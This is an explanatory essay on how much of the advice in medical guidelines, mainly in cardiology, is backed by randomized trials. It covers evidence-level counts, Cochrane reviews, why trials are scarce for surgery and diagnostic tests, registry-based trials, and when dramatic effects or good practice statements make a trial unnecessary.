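The same evidence would get different labels in different rows of the table, so the table can't show that oncologists have better evidence than emergency physicians. Suppose the only study of a new drug is one large, well-run trial showing that it saves lives. An ESMO panel, or an IDSA panel using the old scale, could call that level I. An NCCN panel would typically want more trials before using category 1. In cardiology, an ACC/AHA panel could go no higher than B-R. A panel using GRADE would start at high and might stay there, depending on how precise the result was and how closely the trial's patients matched the ones in the question.

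Emergency medicine has the reverse problem, because a recommendation can reach level A without any randomized trial. If the question is whether a blood test can rule out a disease, ACEP's top class of evidence is a prospective cohort study, which follows patients forward and checks who turns out to have the disease. That design suits the question, but level A recommendations about tests and drugs rest on different kinds of study, and the 11% combines them.

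As in cardiology, the share also depends on which questions a society takes up. ACEP panels choose their questions before they review the evidence, and Venkatesh and colleagues point out that these may be questions with no definitive answer. The share also depends on what reviewers count. Saito and colleagues left ungraded statements out of the 13%, and Lee and Vielemeyer excluded guidelines that didn't use the IDSA format.

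Ranking the specialties is therefore not very useful, but the counts show that cardiology is not unusual. On every scale, most recommendations are below the top level. Wherever we have a figure, around half are in the lower levels, although "lower" can mean a decent cohort study at ESMO and a clinician's opinion at IDSA.

The fields also resemble one another in how often panels make strong recommendations on weak evidence. In gastroenterology, 36% of strong recommendations had low or very low certainty. At ESMO, 37% of grade A recommendations, the most strongly urged, were at levels III to V, up from 29% in the previous editions. These shares are close to the 37% of class I cardiology recommendations that were level C in 2008, but the labels differ, so the exact match is a coincidence. IDSA has since adopted GRADE, and an analysis of 17 of its current guidelines found that almost half of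 the strong recommendations rested on lower-quality evidence, according to Healio's *Many strong IDSA recommendations based on lower-quality evidence, analysis finds* (2021). Ryan Rodriguez, a pharmacist who worked on the analysis, told Healio that clinicians should keep trusting the guidelines but check the level of evidence behind each recommendation.

### Counting patients

Counting the rules in guidelines gives the same weight to a rule doctors use every day as to one they use once a year. Ellis, Mulligan, Rowe and Sackett counted patients instead, in *Inpatient general medicine is evidence based* (Lancet, 1995). They recorded the main diagnosis and main treatment of 109 medical patients in an Oxford hospital, then sorted the treatments into three groups: those with a randomized trial behind them, those with convincing evidence of another kind, and those without substantial evidence.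 According to the summary in *Evidence based general practice* (Gill, Dowell and colleagues, 1996), up to 80% of the treatments had a scientific rationale.

Ellis and colleagues challenged others to repeat the exercise, and several groups ran similar studies. Gill and colleagues reviewed two days of consultations at one suburban general practice. In *Is general inpatient obstetrics and gynaecology evidence-based?* (2006), Khan, Mehr and colleagues followed admissions to a British specialist unit. In *Are therapeutic decisions made on the medical admissions unit any more evidence-based* (2009), Ayre and Walters had a clinical librarian search for the best evidence on each pairing of diagnosis and treatment at a hospital in Nuneaton, England.

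| Study | What it counted | Randomized trials | Other evidence | No substantial evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gill and colleagues | 101 consultations | 31% | 50% | 19% |
| Khan and colleagues | 325 admissions, 1998–99 | 42% | 48% | 10% |
| Ayre and Walters | Diagnosis and treatment pairs, 2008 | 52%, including systematic reviews | 32% | 16% |

These figures are several times the level A shares, partly because the test was easier. One trial was enough for the first column, and Gill and colleagues did not assess the quality of the trials they found. They also asked whether a trial should count if it showed only that a drug lowers blood pressure, not that it prevents heart attacks or deaths. The test for the middle column was easier still. In the general practice study, five GPs and a non-medical arbiter had to agree unanimously that a treatment had convincing evidence without a trial.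 In Waters, Wiebe and colleagues (2006), *Treatment in the pediatric emergency department is evidence based*, an expert committee decided whether a trial was plainly unnecessary for the treatments that lacked one. Some of what these studies call evidence-based would probably be level C in a cardiology guideline.

The trials column is the fairer comparison, and its range of 31% to 52% is still well above the rough estimate that 22% of American cardiology recommendations have a reasonably good randomized trial behind them. The change of unit can explain the rest of the gap, as an invented example shows.

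The share of a guideline's recommendations that trials support tells us very little about the share of patients who get a trial-backed treatment. Suppose a guideline has 20 recommendations, each giving the main treatment for a different condition, and trials support two of them, or 10%. A ward that follows the guideline admits 1,000 patients in a year. Of these, 350 have one of the two conditions with a trial-backed treatment, 250 have the other, and the remaining 400 are spread over 18 rarer conditions, about 22 each. So 600 patients, or 60%, get a main treatment that trials support. If the two trial-backed treatments had been for rare conditions instead, trials would still support 10% of the recommendations, but only about 44 patients would get a trial-backed treatment.

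If each patient also needs nine other decisions, such as when to repeat a scan, how to adjust a dose or when to go home, and no trial has tested any of them, then only 600 of the ward's 10,000 decisions a year have trials behind them. The share falls to 6% for the same patients. Ellis's method records only the main treatment, the part of a patient's care that researchers are most likely to have tested. Gill and colleagues acknowledge that using only the primary diagnosis leaves out much of the complexity of general practice, where one visit may involve several problems.

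The studies were also small and local. Gill and colleagues say that their results from one practice can't be generalised. Sackett (1996), who co-wrote the 1995 paper, nevertheless used audits of this kind to rebut the charge that only people in "ivory towers" can practise evidence-based medicine. The audits do support that rebuttal, since they show that some ordinary teams often use treatments with evidence behind them, but they can't be used to estimate what share of care across a whole health system has such support.

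### Counting treatments in Cochrane reviews

Another approach is to count the treatments themselves. Cochrane, an international network, publishes systematic reviews of treatments, many of which rate the evidence with GRADE. In *The quality of evidence for medical interventions does not improve or worsen*, Howick, Koletsi and colleagues (2020) took a sample of 608 reviews from 2013 and 2014 and looked at those that had since been updated. Of the 151 updates with usable data, 15 (9.9%) had high-quality evidence for the main outcome, 37.1% had moderate, 31.1% low and 21.9% very low. Updating seldom raised the rating, which stayed the same in 103 reviews, fell in 28 and rose in 20. Only six of those 20 rose to high.

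A larger study followed in 2022. Howick, Koletsi and colleagues, in *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective*, drew a random 35% of the Cochrane reviews published from 2008 to early 2021. They kept the 1,567 treatments that researchers had compared with a placebo, no treatment or usual care, and that had a GRADE rating. Then they narrowed the group in stages:

- 158 (10.1%) had high-quality evidence for the first-listed main outcome.
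- 106 (6.8%) also had a statistically significant benefit.
- 87 (5.6%) were also effective in the judgment of the people who wrote the review.

The 5.6% is the share of treatments that passed all three tests, not the share that work. A treatment with moderate evidence of a real benefit fails, and 30% of the treatments had moderate as their best rating. A treatment also fails if excellent evidence showed no useful effect, which is true of up to 71 of the 158 treatments with a high rating.

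Of the 1,567 treatments in the Cochrane reviews, 94% had been tested by randomized trials alone, yet only one in ten had high-quality evidence. A shortage of trials is only part of the problem, because many of the trials that researchers do run are too small, too biased or too inconsistent to settle the question. Minor advice added by panels also can't be the only reason that so few guideline recommendations have strong evidence, since Cochrane reviews cover treatments that somebody thought worth reviewing.

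However, the studies don't measure the care that patients receive, because a treatment that almost nobody uses counts as much as one that millions take. Howick and colleagues acknowledge that treatments with dramatic effects may never need a systematic review, which would make their figure too low, although they think such treatments are very rare. They also excluded treatments compared only with another active treatment, which is how researchers often test a new drug when a good one already exists. In *Only one in ten medical treatments are backed by high-quality evidence*, an article in The Conversation about the 2020 study, Howick adds that GRADE may be too harsh for some subjects. People in an exercise trial know whether they are exercising, so the trial can't be blinded and gets a lower rating however well the researchers run it.

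### The claim that 10% to 20% of medicine is evidence-based

The "one in ten" headline resembles a much older claim. Gill and colleagues describe the 1995 Lancet paper as a challenge to the belief that less than 20% of medical practice had a basis in scientific evidence. People usually trace the figure to a 1978 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which cited an estimate that controlled trials had shown only 10% to 20% of the procedures then in use to be effective. The report did not count the procedures itself.

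In later retellings, "procedures" became "medicine", and a lack of controlled trials became a lack of evidence. Ellis's result contradicts the retold version, at least for the main treatments on one hospital's wards. It doesn't contradict the original estimate, because a small number of well-tested procedures could account for most of the treatment on those wards. The Cochrane figure of one in ten doesn't confirm the original estimate either. Nearly all the treatments in that sample had been tested in randomized trials, so many of those with a favourable result might have counted as proven by the 1978 standard.

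## Which recommendations lack trials, and why the share has not grown

Cardiology's level A share of 8% to 14% is an average over different kinds of advice. A single guideline may cover which drug to give, when to replace a valve, which scan to order and how a hospital should organise its care, and researchers can test some of these far more easily than others. Two studies sorted recommendations by subject to find where trials are missing.

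van Dijk, Grobbee and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic breakdown of the levels of evidence*, took the 27 ESC guidelines that were current in May 2019 and classified all 3,531 recommendations by what they asked the doctor to do. Of these, 499 (14.1%) were level A. Fanaroff, Fudim and colleagues (2020), in *Levels of evidence supporting drug, device, and other recommendations*, did the same for 2,934 ACC/AHA recommendations, of which 257 (8.8%) were level A.

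| Subject | ESC recommendations | ESC level A share | ACC/AHA recommendations | ACC/AHA level A share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | 156 | 25.0% | 83 | 16.9% |
| Drugs | 1,245 | 19.0% | 784 | 14.7% |
| Minimally invasive procedures | 341 | 18.4% | 216 | 6.0% |
| Open surgery | 367 | 5.4% | 274 | 2.6% |
| Scans and other tests outside the laboratory | 486 | 4.3% | 503 | under 8% |

Of the 378 European recommendations on non-invasive tests, such as heart scans, 3.7% are level A and two-thirds are level C. The two teams defined their categories differently, which may explain part of the large gap on minimally invasive procedures.

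In the American guidelines, drugs account for 27% of all recommendations and about 45% of level A recommendations. But even among drug recommendations, where trials are most common, only 19% in Europe and under 15% in America reach level A. The mix of subjects therefore lowers the overall level A share by five or six percentage points, which accounts for only a small part of the shortfall.

Among strong recommendations (classes I and III), the European share rises to about 30% for both drugs and minimally invasive procedures, but it is only 9.1% for open surgery and 8.7% for diagnosis. Three-quarters of the ESC's recommendations on valvular and congenital heart disease were level C. Van Dijk and colleagues attribute this to the large number that concern open operations.

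The researchers also found many recommendations that had little to do with treating individual patients. A third of the ESC's 2016 guideline on preventing cardiovascular disease dealt with policy, including a class I, level C recommendation to raise fuel taxes. Other guidelines covered the training of junior doctors and advised doctors to explain a diagnosis to the patient. Van Dijk and colleagues argue that such statements often contain political opinions that are almost impossible to back with solid evidence, and they propose moving them to separate policy documents.

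Removing recommendations that are unlikely to be tested in trials would hardly change the American level A share. Of the 2,934 recommendations in Fanaroff and colleagues' 2020 count, 160 concerned health services or policy, and about eight of those were level A. Without those 160, the share would rise from 8.8% to 9.0%. An editorial quoted by WRVO (2019) points out that nobody is likely to run a trial of taking a medical history from a patient with symptoms of heart failure, but only 37 recommendations in the count concerned the history and physical examination.

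### Surgery and tests

Operations are harder to test in trials than pills because their results vary with the surgeon, the technique and the care afterwards. Surgeons know which operation they performed, and it is hard to keep patients from knowing. A trial also needs equipoise, meaning real uncertainty among doctors about which treatment is better, because a surgeon who is convinced that one operation works better will not let chance decide who gets it.

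*Assessing the Evidence Behind Guidelines in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Valderrama, Gochi and colleagues, 2026) counted 714 recommendations in 24 American guidelines on heart and chest surgery. Only 52 (7%) were level A, and half of the guidelines had none. The team excluded seven other guidelines because they relied on expert opinion, so 7% is probably too high for the field as a whole. The guidelines with the highest level A shares, on oesophageal cancer (44% of only nine recommendations) and atrial fibrillation, dealt largely with medical treatment. The team also cites a review of 93 randomized trials in cardiothoracic surgery, which found frequent weaknesses in sample size, blinding and the assessment of surgical technique.

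A test such as a scan helps a patient only if the result changes the treatment and the new treatment works better, so a trial of the test has to detect a much smaller effect across the whole group than a trial of the treatment would.

Suppose a drug cuts deaths from 10% to 8%. A trial with the usual statistical settings (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm) would need about 3,200 patients in each group. Now suppose a scan identifies the one patient in ten who needs that drug and would not otherwise get it. If the scan has no side effects and makes no difference to the other nine, it cuts deaths in the whole group from 10% to 9.8%. That effect is a tenth as large, so the trial needs about a hundred times as many patients, roughly 350,000 in each group.

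Real trials avoid some of this by enrolling patients whose treatment is likely to depend on the result. *Randomized or real-world* (Frumento and Gimelli, 2025) discusses two well-known trials, SCOT-HEART, which randomized patients to test CT scans of the heart's arteries, and ISCHEMIA, which compared invasive with conservative treatment in patients selected by tests of heart function. Trials of testing strategies are therefore possible, but panels still seldom rate their advice on heart CT level A.

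A randomized trial is the wrong design for some questions about tests. To find out how often a scan misses a blocked artery, researchers compare its results with those of a more reliable test in the same patients. Van Dijk and colleagues accept level B for recommendations about accuracy, but want randomized trials to show what happens to patients when doctors start using a new test. The European labels in their count didn't separate these two questions, so the low share of level A recommendations for tests is partly due to using a scale designed for treatments.

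Laboratory tests are an exception, with some of the highest shares in both counts. Many of these recommendations probably concern blood tests that doctors use to choose or monitor a treatment already tested in trials, such as a cholesterol drug, so the label may be based on trials of the treatment.

### Who pays for trials

Pierluigi Tricoci, who led the 2009 count, says in Duke Health's *Guidelines Study Reveals Big Gaps in Evidence Supporting Cardiology Care* that most American trials have sponsors trying to bring a new drug to market, and that few funders will pay for a large trial that doesn't involve a new product. His 2009 paper added that company trials often enrol narrowly selected patients because the aim is to satisfy a regulator. A panel may therefore have good evidence that a drug works in the trial's patients but still have to guess about older patients or about when to stop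 the drug.

The incentive to fund trials weakens further after doctors adopt a treatment. Lown Institute's *More clarity and evidence needed in cardiology guidelines* suggests that a manufacturer has little reason to fund a trial that could show its established product doesn't work. The same applies to a trial comparing two old drugs that both sell well.

The figures by subject only partly fit this explanation. Drug recommendations have more trial support than surgical ones, and surgery has no manufacturer. But devices such as pacemakers do have manufacturers, and only 5.5% of the American device recommendations were level A. Commercial interest is evidently not enough without a strong requirement to run trials, like the one regulators impose on new drugs. The best-supported subject in the 2020 American count was lifestyle and counselling, with 25.9% at level A, although advice such as eating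 less salt has no manufacturer. Public bodies and charities presumably paid for many of those trials, which suggests that the gaps elsewhere depend on funders' choices as well as on the difficulty of the research.

### New recommendations

The share of recommendations backed by strong trial evidence can stay the same as trials accumulate, because a successful trial often raises more questions than it settles. Suppose a guideline has 100 recommendations, 20 of them at level A. A new trial confirms an earlier one, and the panel moves its recommendation on a drug from level B to level A. Doctors then want to know whether the drug works in people over 80, whether it works in people with kidney disease, whether half the dose is enough, whether it is safe with a blood thinner, and how long to continue it. The panel adds a recommendation on each question, all at level B or C. The guideline now has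 21 level A recommendations out of 105, which is still 20%. After ten such trials it has 30 out of 150, also 20%.

The lower the share of recommendations backed by trials, the more new recommendations it takes to keep that share from rising. At 20%, it takes five for each settled question. At 10% it takes ten, and at the 8.5% found in the 2019 American count it takes nearly twelve.

Something like this seems to have happened before 2008. In the six ACC/AHA guidelines that Tricoci and colleagues could compare with an earlier edition, about one in seven of the added recommendations was level A, close to the share in the earlier editions.

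The explanation fits the later period less well. In the invented guideline, the number of level A recommendations rises from 20 to 30 while the share stays flat. In the real guidelines that Fanaroff and colleagues compared in 2019, the median number hardly changed, so they conclude that new questions can't fully explain the flat share. The 16 European guidelines did get longer, from 2,112 recommendations in total to 2,447, but the American ones got shorter.

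*Evolution of the American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association* (DuBose-Briski, Yao and colleagues, 2019) studied that shortening by comparing 16 ACC/AHA guidelines from 2008–2012 with 19 from 2013–2017. It included the focused updates that Tricoci and colleagues (2009) and Fanaroff and colleagues (2019) left out.

| Level | 2008–2012 | 2013–2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 343 (12.6%) | 223 (11.2%) | −35% |
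| B | 1,151 (42.4%) | 1,060 (53.1%) | −8% |
| C | 1,219 (44.9%) | 715 (35.8%) | −41% |
| All | 2,713 | 1,998 | −26% |

More than two-thirds of the reduction came from level C, and the paper is right that the guidelines increasingly play down expert opinion. It also concludes that they increasingly emphasise high-quality evidence, but the panels removed or relabelled more than a third of the level A recommendations, nearly the same proportion as at level C. If they had cut only level C recommendations, the level A share would have risen to about 16%. The panels removed or relabelled the smallest proportion at level B, where recommendations in newer guidelines mostly rest on observational studies.

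The STEMI guideline went from 428 recommendations to 132, which accounts for 41% of the total reduction. DuBose-Briski and colleagues counted focused updates, so their results weaken the objection that counts without these updates miss the newest trials.

### Labels and definitions

In the table by subject, 19.0% of the ESC's drug recommendations were level A, against 14.7% of the ACC/AHA's, and the ESC's share was also higher for laboratory tests and surgery. The ESC's higher overall share therefore can't be mainly the result of writing more about drugs. Some of the difference may come from the questions each panel chose, but the two societies also seem to label similar evidence differently. Valderrama and colleagues note that assigning a level is subjective even when panels share one scale.

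Strict or generous labelling affects the size of the share, but it can explain a trend only if labelling habits change or the society rewrites the definitions. The tighter American definition of level A may have moved some treatments with mediocre trials down to level B, though we can't tell how many from the published counts.

The ESC's new scale is likely to lower the share of its recommendations rated level A. Under the revision by Jüni, Antoniou and colleagues, published in May 2025, level A usually requires at least two trials that are large enough and free of major bias, with a pooled result that is very unlikely to come from chance. For a treatment meant to be better than the alternative, the suggested threshold is a P value below 0.005, meaning that a difference so large would appear less than once in 200 times if the treatment did nothing. The usual threshold is 0.05, or once in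 20. If two good trials have a pooled P value of 0.02, the old definition would have allowed level A, but the new one gives B1, the upper half of level B.

By contrast, the share of recommendations on tests that reach the top level of evidence could rise without new trials if a new scale lets good accuracy studies qualify. The ESC asked a second task force to design this separate scale for diagnosis and prediction, because the best study design for a test differs from the best design for a drug.

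### Questions that leave the guideline

Guidelines also lose level A recommendations when better treatments replace older ones. Suppose two trials show that a drug is better than a placebo, and a panel gives it level A. Then one large trial finds that a newer drug is better still. The panel drops the old drug and recommends the newer one at level B, because only one trial supports it, so the guideline has one fewer level A recommendation even though the treatment has improved.

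This turnover, together with tighter definitions, could explain why the absolute number has barely moved. The other causes, the difficulty and cost of trials, explain why the number is low but not why it has barely changed, because researchers have kept completing trials. Cardiology also produces a lot of research. The American College of Cardiology's *New in Clinical Guidance* (2026) reports that a simple search of PubMed, the main index of medical papers, finds more than 125,000 cardiovascular articles published in 2025.

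The counts of level A recommendations don't measure turnover. If a panel adds ten and drops ten others, the total is the same as if it had changed nothing, but the two cases mean very different things for patients. To track turnover, researchers would have to follow each level A recommendation into the next edition and record whether the panel kept, relabelled or removed it, and why, since panels sometimes cut good advice just to shorten a document.

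### Attempts to raise the share

In 2009, Tricoci and colleagues called for more funding for trials of existing treatments, closer cooperation in choosing research questions, and cheaper trials. Robert Califf, a co-author, hoped that year's US economic stimulus package would pay for some comparisons between treatments. Over the next decade, public bodies and companies formed partnerships to fund trials on questions that matter to patients, and specialists in several areas of cardiology met to draw up shared research agendas.

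Researchers also changed how they ran trials. The underlying idea dates from 1967, when Schwartz and Lellouch distinguished explanatory trials, which test whether a treatment can work in carefully selected patients, from pragmatic trials, which test whether it does work in ordinary practice. *Registry or randomization* describes the registry-based randomized trial as an attempt to combine the strengths of trials and registries. Hospitals already enter their patients in a registry, so researchers can use it to find suitable patients, assign treatments by chance, and look up who later died or returned to hospital. Such a trial can cost less than a conventional one and include a wider range of patients.

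Swedish cardiologists were early users of registry-based randomised trials. *Conducting a registry-based randomised trial (REDOX) in chronic respiratory failure* lists several of their trials, including TASTE, which tested suctioning out the clot before opening a blocked artery in STEMI patients. Another, DETO2X, compared oxygen with ordinary air for heart attack patients whose blood oxygen was not severely low. The answer mattered to hospitals, but a company would have had little reason to pay for the trial.

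Registry-based trials can also be very large. The systematic review *Registry-based randomised controlled trials* includes PEPTIC, which compared two established kinds of drug for preventing stomach ulcers in patients on ventilators. PEPTIC enrolled 26,982 people in 50 intensive care units and used existing databases in several countries to identify patients and collect their outcomes.

These trials suit questions about treatments that doctors already use and outcomes that registries record reliably, such as death. They help less with a new operation that few surgeons have learned, or with outcomes such as pain that many registries don't record. Van Dijk and colleagues and Valderrama and colleagues both suggest more pragmatic trials in surgery, but these would still need surgeons willing to assign operations at random.

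The American labels also discourage such trials. One trial can't reach level A by itself, so a successful registry-based trial may reach only B-R at first, and a funder has little reason to pay for a second trial of a question that most doctors consider settled. The share of recommendations backed by any good randomized trial might be a better measure of these efforts. The newer American labels make that possible by splitting level B, though most published counts still combine the two kinds.

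Gomes and colleagues suggest a cheaper step, in which guideline committees would tell researchers which recommendations lack support and ask them to analyze existing national databases. That could move many recommendations from level C to level B, but it wouldn't add any at level A, because these analyses are observational.

The counts published since 2024 show no clear effect of the new kinds of trial on the share of recommendations at level A. Gomes and colleagues found that the share in the 2024 guidelines was only slightly above the average since 2013. In cardiothoracic surgery, Valderrama and colleagues found no level A recommendations among the 60 in the three newest guidelines they counted, from 2024 and 2025. The count of ESC guidelines did show a small rise between editions, but it didn't test whether the new kinds of trial were responsible.

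Delay may be part of the reason. A large trial takes years, and the ACC and AHA fully revise a guideline only every four years or more, so a trial planned around a gap in a 2015 guideline may have been published too late for the next edition. The share might also have fallen without the registry-based trials. Nobody can check this from the counts, because cardiology was one of the specialties that used such trials most, and there is no similar field without them for comparison.

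## When a recommendation can do without a randomized trial

A low share of level A recommendations would be little cause for concern if most of the others were too obviously right to need a trial. The best-known argument for this is a satirical paper, *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*. Smith and Pell (2003) searched medical databases for randomized trials of parachutes in jumps from more than 100 metres and found none. By the standards that critics apply to medical treatments, the case for parachutes therefore rests on anecdote and observation.

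Smith and Pell then raised the usual objections to observational evidence. At least one person has survived a fall of more than 10,000 metres without a parachute, and some people have died using one. People who jump without a parachute probably have more psychiatric illness than people who use one, so the difference in deaths might only reflect who chooses to jump without one. In the case of parachutes, these objections are absurd. Smith and Pell conclude that we must either allow common sense "under exceptional circumstances" or ban parachutes outside a proper trial.

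If every recommendation needed a randomized trial, nobody could recommend parachutes, so some recommendations must be sound without one. But to justify a level A share of about 10%, we would need to know that a large part of the remaining 90% are also exceptions. Smith and Pell don't claim this. They also point out that women who took hormone replacement therapy had less heart disease in observational studies, but randomized trials showed that the treatment raised their risk.

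### Effects too large for confounding to explain

In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007) proposed a rule for separating treatments that need no randomized trial, such as parachutes, from those that do, such as hormone therapy. Under their rule, doctors can trust an effect without a trial if the recovery rate with treatment is more than ten times the rate without it (a rate ratio above 10), and if chance would produce such a difference less than once in 100 times.

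One of their examples is a child with a bead stuck in one nostril. The mother covers the other nostril and blows into the child's mouth, and the bead comes out within ten seconds. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed there for 720 ten-second periods. Counting those as half a success, to avoid dividing by zero, gives a rate ratio of 1 ÷ (0.5/720), or 1,440. The same calculation for a birthmark that hasn't changed in ten years and fades within three months of laser treatment gives 80. Speed matters because a quick change after a long period without change is unlikely to be a coincidence.

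A little algebra shows why ten is a reasonable threshold. Suppose a treatment does nothing, but doctors tend to give it to fitter patients, who recover R times as often as frail ones. Let p1 be the share of treated patients who are fit and p0 the share of untreated patients who are fit. If frail patients recover at rate r, the average rate among treated patients is r(1 − p1) + rRp1, which simplifies to r(1 + p1(R − 1)). The untreated average has the same form, with p0 in place of p1. Dividing one by the other cancels r:

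spurious rate ratio = (1 + p1(R − 1)) / (1 + p0(R − 1))

| How much more often fit patients recover (R) | Fit among treated (p1) | Fit among untreated (p0) | Spurious rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 20% | 1.33 |
| 4 | 60% | 20% | 1.75 |
| 20 | 60% | 20% | 2.58 |
| 20 | 90% | 5% | 9.28 |

The spurious ratio can't exceed either R or p1/p0. A ratio above 10 would therefore require fit patients to recover more than ten times as often as frail ones and to be more than ten times as common in the treated group as in the untreated group. Doctors would probably notice such a factor. Several confounders can together produce a larger ratio, but four independent ones as strong as the one in the second row give only 9.4, so it would take five to pass 10.

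Most treatments in cardiology have much smaller effects. A drug that cuts deaths from 10% to 8% has a rate ratio of 1.25, and a confounder that only doubles the rate could produce a larger ratio, as the first row of the table shows. Glasziou and colleagues put the apparent effect of hormone replacement therapy at a ratio of about 2, which ordinary confounding could also easily produce.

The formula accounts only for confounding. Doctors are also more likely to report a success than a failure, so Glasziou and colleagues looked for a series of cases and found one in which the mother's kiss worked for 15 of 19 children. Many illnesses improve by themselves, so before-and-after comparisons are most reliable when a condition is stable or steadily getting worse, and much less reliable for asthma, migraine or depression, which come and go.

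### Where the rule stops

Glasziou and colleagues list 16 treatments that doctors accepted without trials because the effects were so dramatic. They include insulin for diabetes, ether for anaesthesia, and an electric shock for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that soon kills. The ACC/AHA scale cannot give such treatments its top label, level A, because that label requires randomized trials. A panel using GRADE, however, can raise its rating when an effect is very large. To that extent, the share of recommendations rated level A understates how much doctors know.

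But a dramatic effect can show that a treatment works without showing that it works better than the alternatives. An operation for severe heartburn that wraps part of the stomach around the gullet reduced the share of patients with abnormal test results from about 95% to 5%. The rate ratio, calculated from the exact numbers, was 22 (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 49). Glasziou and colleagues conclude that the operation obviously works, but that only trials can show whether it works better than drugs or other operations. Guideline panels often have to make this comparison, because most patients already have some treatment available.

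A treatment can also work dramatically in the patients who need it but have a small average effect when given to everyone at risk. Semrau, Aidelsburger and Israel (2023), in *Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine*, argue that a control group adds nothing when untreated patients are almost certain to die soon. (One of the article's listed affiliations is with a ZOLL company, and ZOLL makes defibrillators.) This is a good argument for shocking a patient in ventricular fibrillation, but a weaker one for giving a defibrillator to everyone who might develop the rhythm, since most of them may never need a shock and some may have complications from the device. The rate ratio for the whole group could be close to 1.

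A recent cancer trial without a control group is a borderline case. The first 12 patients who received dostarlimab, an immune drug, for a particular type of rectal cancer all had a complete response, meaning that doctors could no longer detect the tumour. None had needed the usual surgery, chemotherapy or radiotherapy. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* uses the result to discuss when randomization becomes unnecessary. The drug clearly has an effect, because such tumours don't normally disappear. But even if its true response rate were only 78%, all 12 patients would respond about one time in 20. Twelve patients are also too few to show whether people who skip surgery live as long as people who have it.

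### Good practice statements

Some advice needs no trial even though its effect is not dramatic, such as the advice to check on patients after a procedure. Researchers are unlikely ever to compare this with no follow-up, so a panel using GRADE would find little direct evidence and would normally have to make a weak recommendation. GRADE instead lets the panel issue a good practice statement without rating the evidence, and clinicians are meant to read it as a strong recommendation.

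Guyatt, Alonso-Coello and colleagues (2016), in *Guideline panels should seldom make good practice statements*, set five conditions for using one:

- The statement is clear and tells clinicians what to do.
- Clinicians need the message, because without it some would do the wrong thing.
- Following it would do much more good than harm, once the panel has considered all the consequences.
- Collecting and summarising the evidence would be a poor use of the panel's time.
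- The panel sets out its reasoning, including how the indirect evidence supports the statement.

An earlier version of the guidance suggested asking whether the opposite advice would be laughable.

Norris (2024), in *GRADE Good Practice Statements*, argues that these conditions are too loose. The third and fourth depend on the panel's opinion of evidence it has not formally reviewed, while the need for a message and a written rationale applies to any recommendation. She is most concerned about panels that search for evidence, find too little for the strong recommendation they want, and then issue a good practice statement instead, which hides the lack of evidence by implying that none was needed.

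Some panels do use similar labels where evidence is missing or insufficient. *From evidence to action*, an Italian guideline on stroke patients who fail to notice one side of the space around them, gives "indications for good clinical practice" on two questions because the panel found no studies comparing the treatments. The guideline states that these indications rest on clinical experience and unanimous agreement. *Study protocol for developing deprescribing clinical practice guidelines*, a plan for guidelines on stopping medicines, allows good practice statements based on expert opinion where evidence is insufficient.

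Other panels are stricter. The *ARDS Clinical Practice Guideline 2021*, on a severe form of lung failure, required 90% of the panel to agree before it issued a good practice statement. The guideline used a separate label, "in our practice", to describe what doctors currently do where there is not enough evidence for a recommendation.

The available figures show that guideline panels underuse the label "good practice statement" far more than they overuse it. Dewidar, Lotfi and colleagues (2022; abstract circulated by HIFA, a health information network) examined 3,726 statements in 253 COVID-19 guidelines. They judged that 2,375 (64%) qualified as good practice statements, but the panels had given only 27 of these the label. Five other statements seem to have carried the label without meeting the conditions. Norris cites an analysis of World Health Organization guidelines, which found that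 18% of the strong recommendations with low-quality evidence should have been good practice statements.

The 64% figure is probably the best evidence that much untested advice is obvious. If that figure held in cardiology, most level C recommendations might need no trial. But COVID-19 was a new disease, and guidelines on it may have contained more basic advice than usual. The figure also depends on the conditions that Norris finds too subjective. She thinks panels were right to issue ordinary recommendations early in the pandemic, when they had to rely on studies of related viruses.

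Norris proposes replacing the label with several narrower ones that show what the advice rests on. Advice about drug doses might rest on chemistry, advice on how to carry out a treatment on experience, and a statement about patients' rights on ethics. The advice to wear a parachute would rest on physics and need no trial. The scheme would make level C easier to interpret, since opinion about facts would no longer share a label with matters of principle, but she says it still needs testing.

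### Treatments that authors have compared to parachutes

If experts could reliably recognise a parachute, trials of the treatments they call parachutes should nearly always succeed. Hayes, Kaestner and colleagues checked this in 2018. Of 822 articles that cited Smith and Pell, 35 compared a specific medical practice to a parachute. Researchers had completed, started or planned randomized trials of 22 of these practices. Of the 16 practices with results, six (38%) had a clear benefit, five failed and five had mixed results. For the other six, two trials had been halted and four were still running.

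*The use and meaning of the parachute metaphor in biomedicine* repeated the exercise for articles from April 2016 to September 2020. It found 21 comparisons to parachutes, 14 of them about practices with completed trials, and classed seven of those 14 claims as refuted, five as supported and two as mixed. The two sets overlap a little, since stents for narrowed kidney arteries appear in both.

Some of the trials in the later paper don't closely match the claims they are cited against. One article had called scans for critically ill patients common sense, and the paper counts that claim as refuted by a trial comparing an immediate whole-body CT scan with conventional imaging and selective CT. Patients in both groups could have scans, so the trial didn't test whether scanning helps. Another claim concerned plasma for bleeding patients, but one of the two trials cited against it compared two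 salt solutions, saline and Plasma-Lyte A. The count of seven refuted claims is therefore probably too high.

The five supported claims can be compared with Glasziou's threshold of ten:

| Practice and outcome | Without treatment | With treatment | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitral valve repair through a catheter: hospital stays | 67.9% | 35.8% | 1.9 |
| Nusinersen for spinal muscular atrophy: improved movement | 26% | 57% | 2.2 |
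| Clot-dissolving drug for stroke: disability | 52.4% | 45.2% | 1.2 |
| Drug that raises platelet counts: platelet response | 3% | 47% | 15.7 |
| Covered stents in liver disease: deaths | 93% | 52% | 1.8 |

Only the platelet drug passes, and its outcome is a laboratory measurement. That trial also enrolled patients with a bone marrow disease, but the original claim was about low platelets caused by chemotherapy. The figures in the last row look like the trial's survival rates, with the groups reversed. If so, deaths fell from 48% to 7%, a ratio of about 7. These practices were worth adopting, but doctors could not safely have inferred most of their benefits from observation alone.

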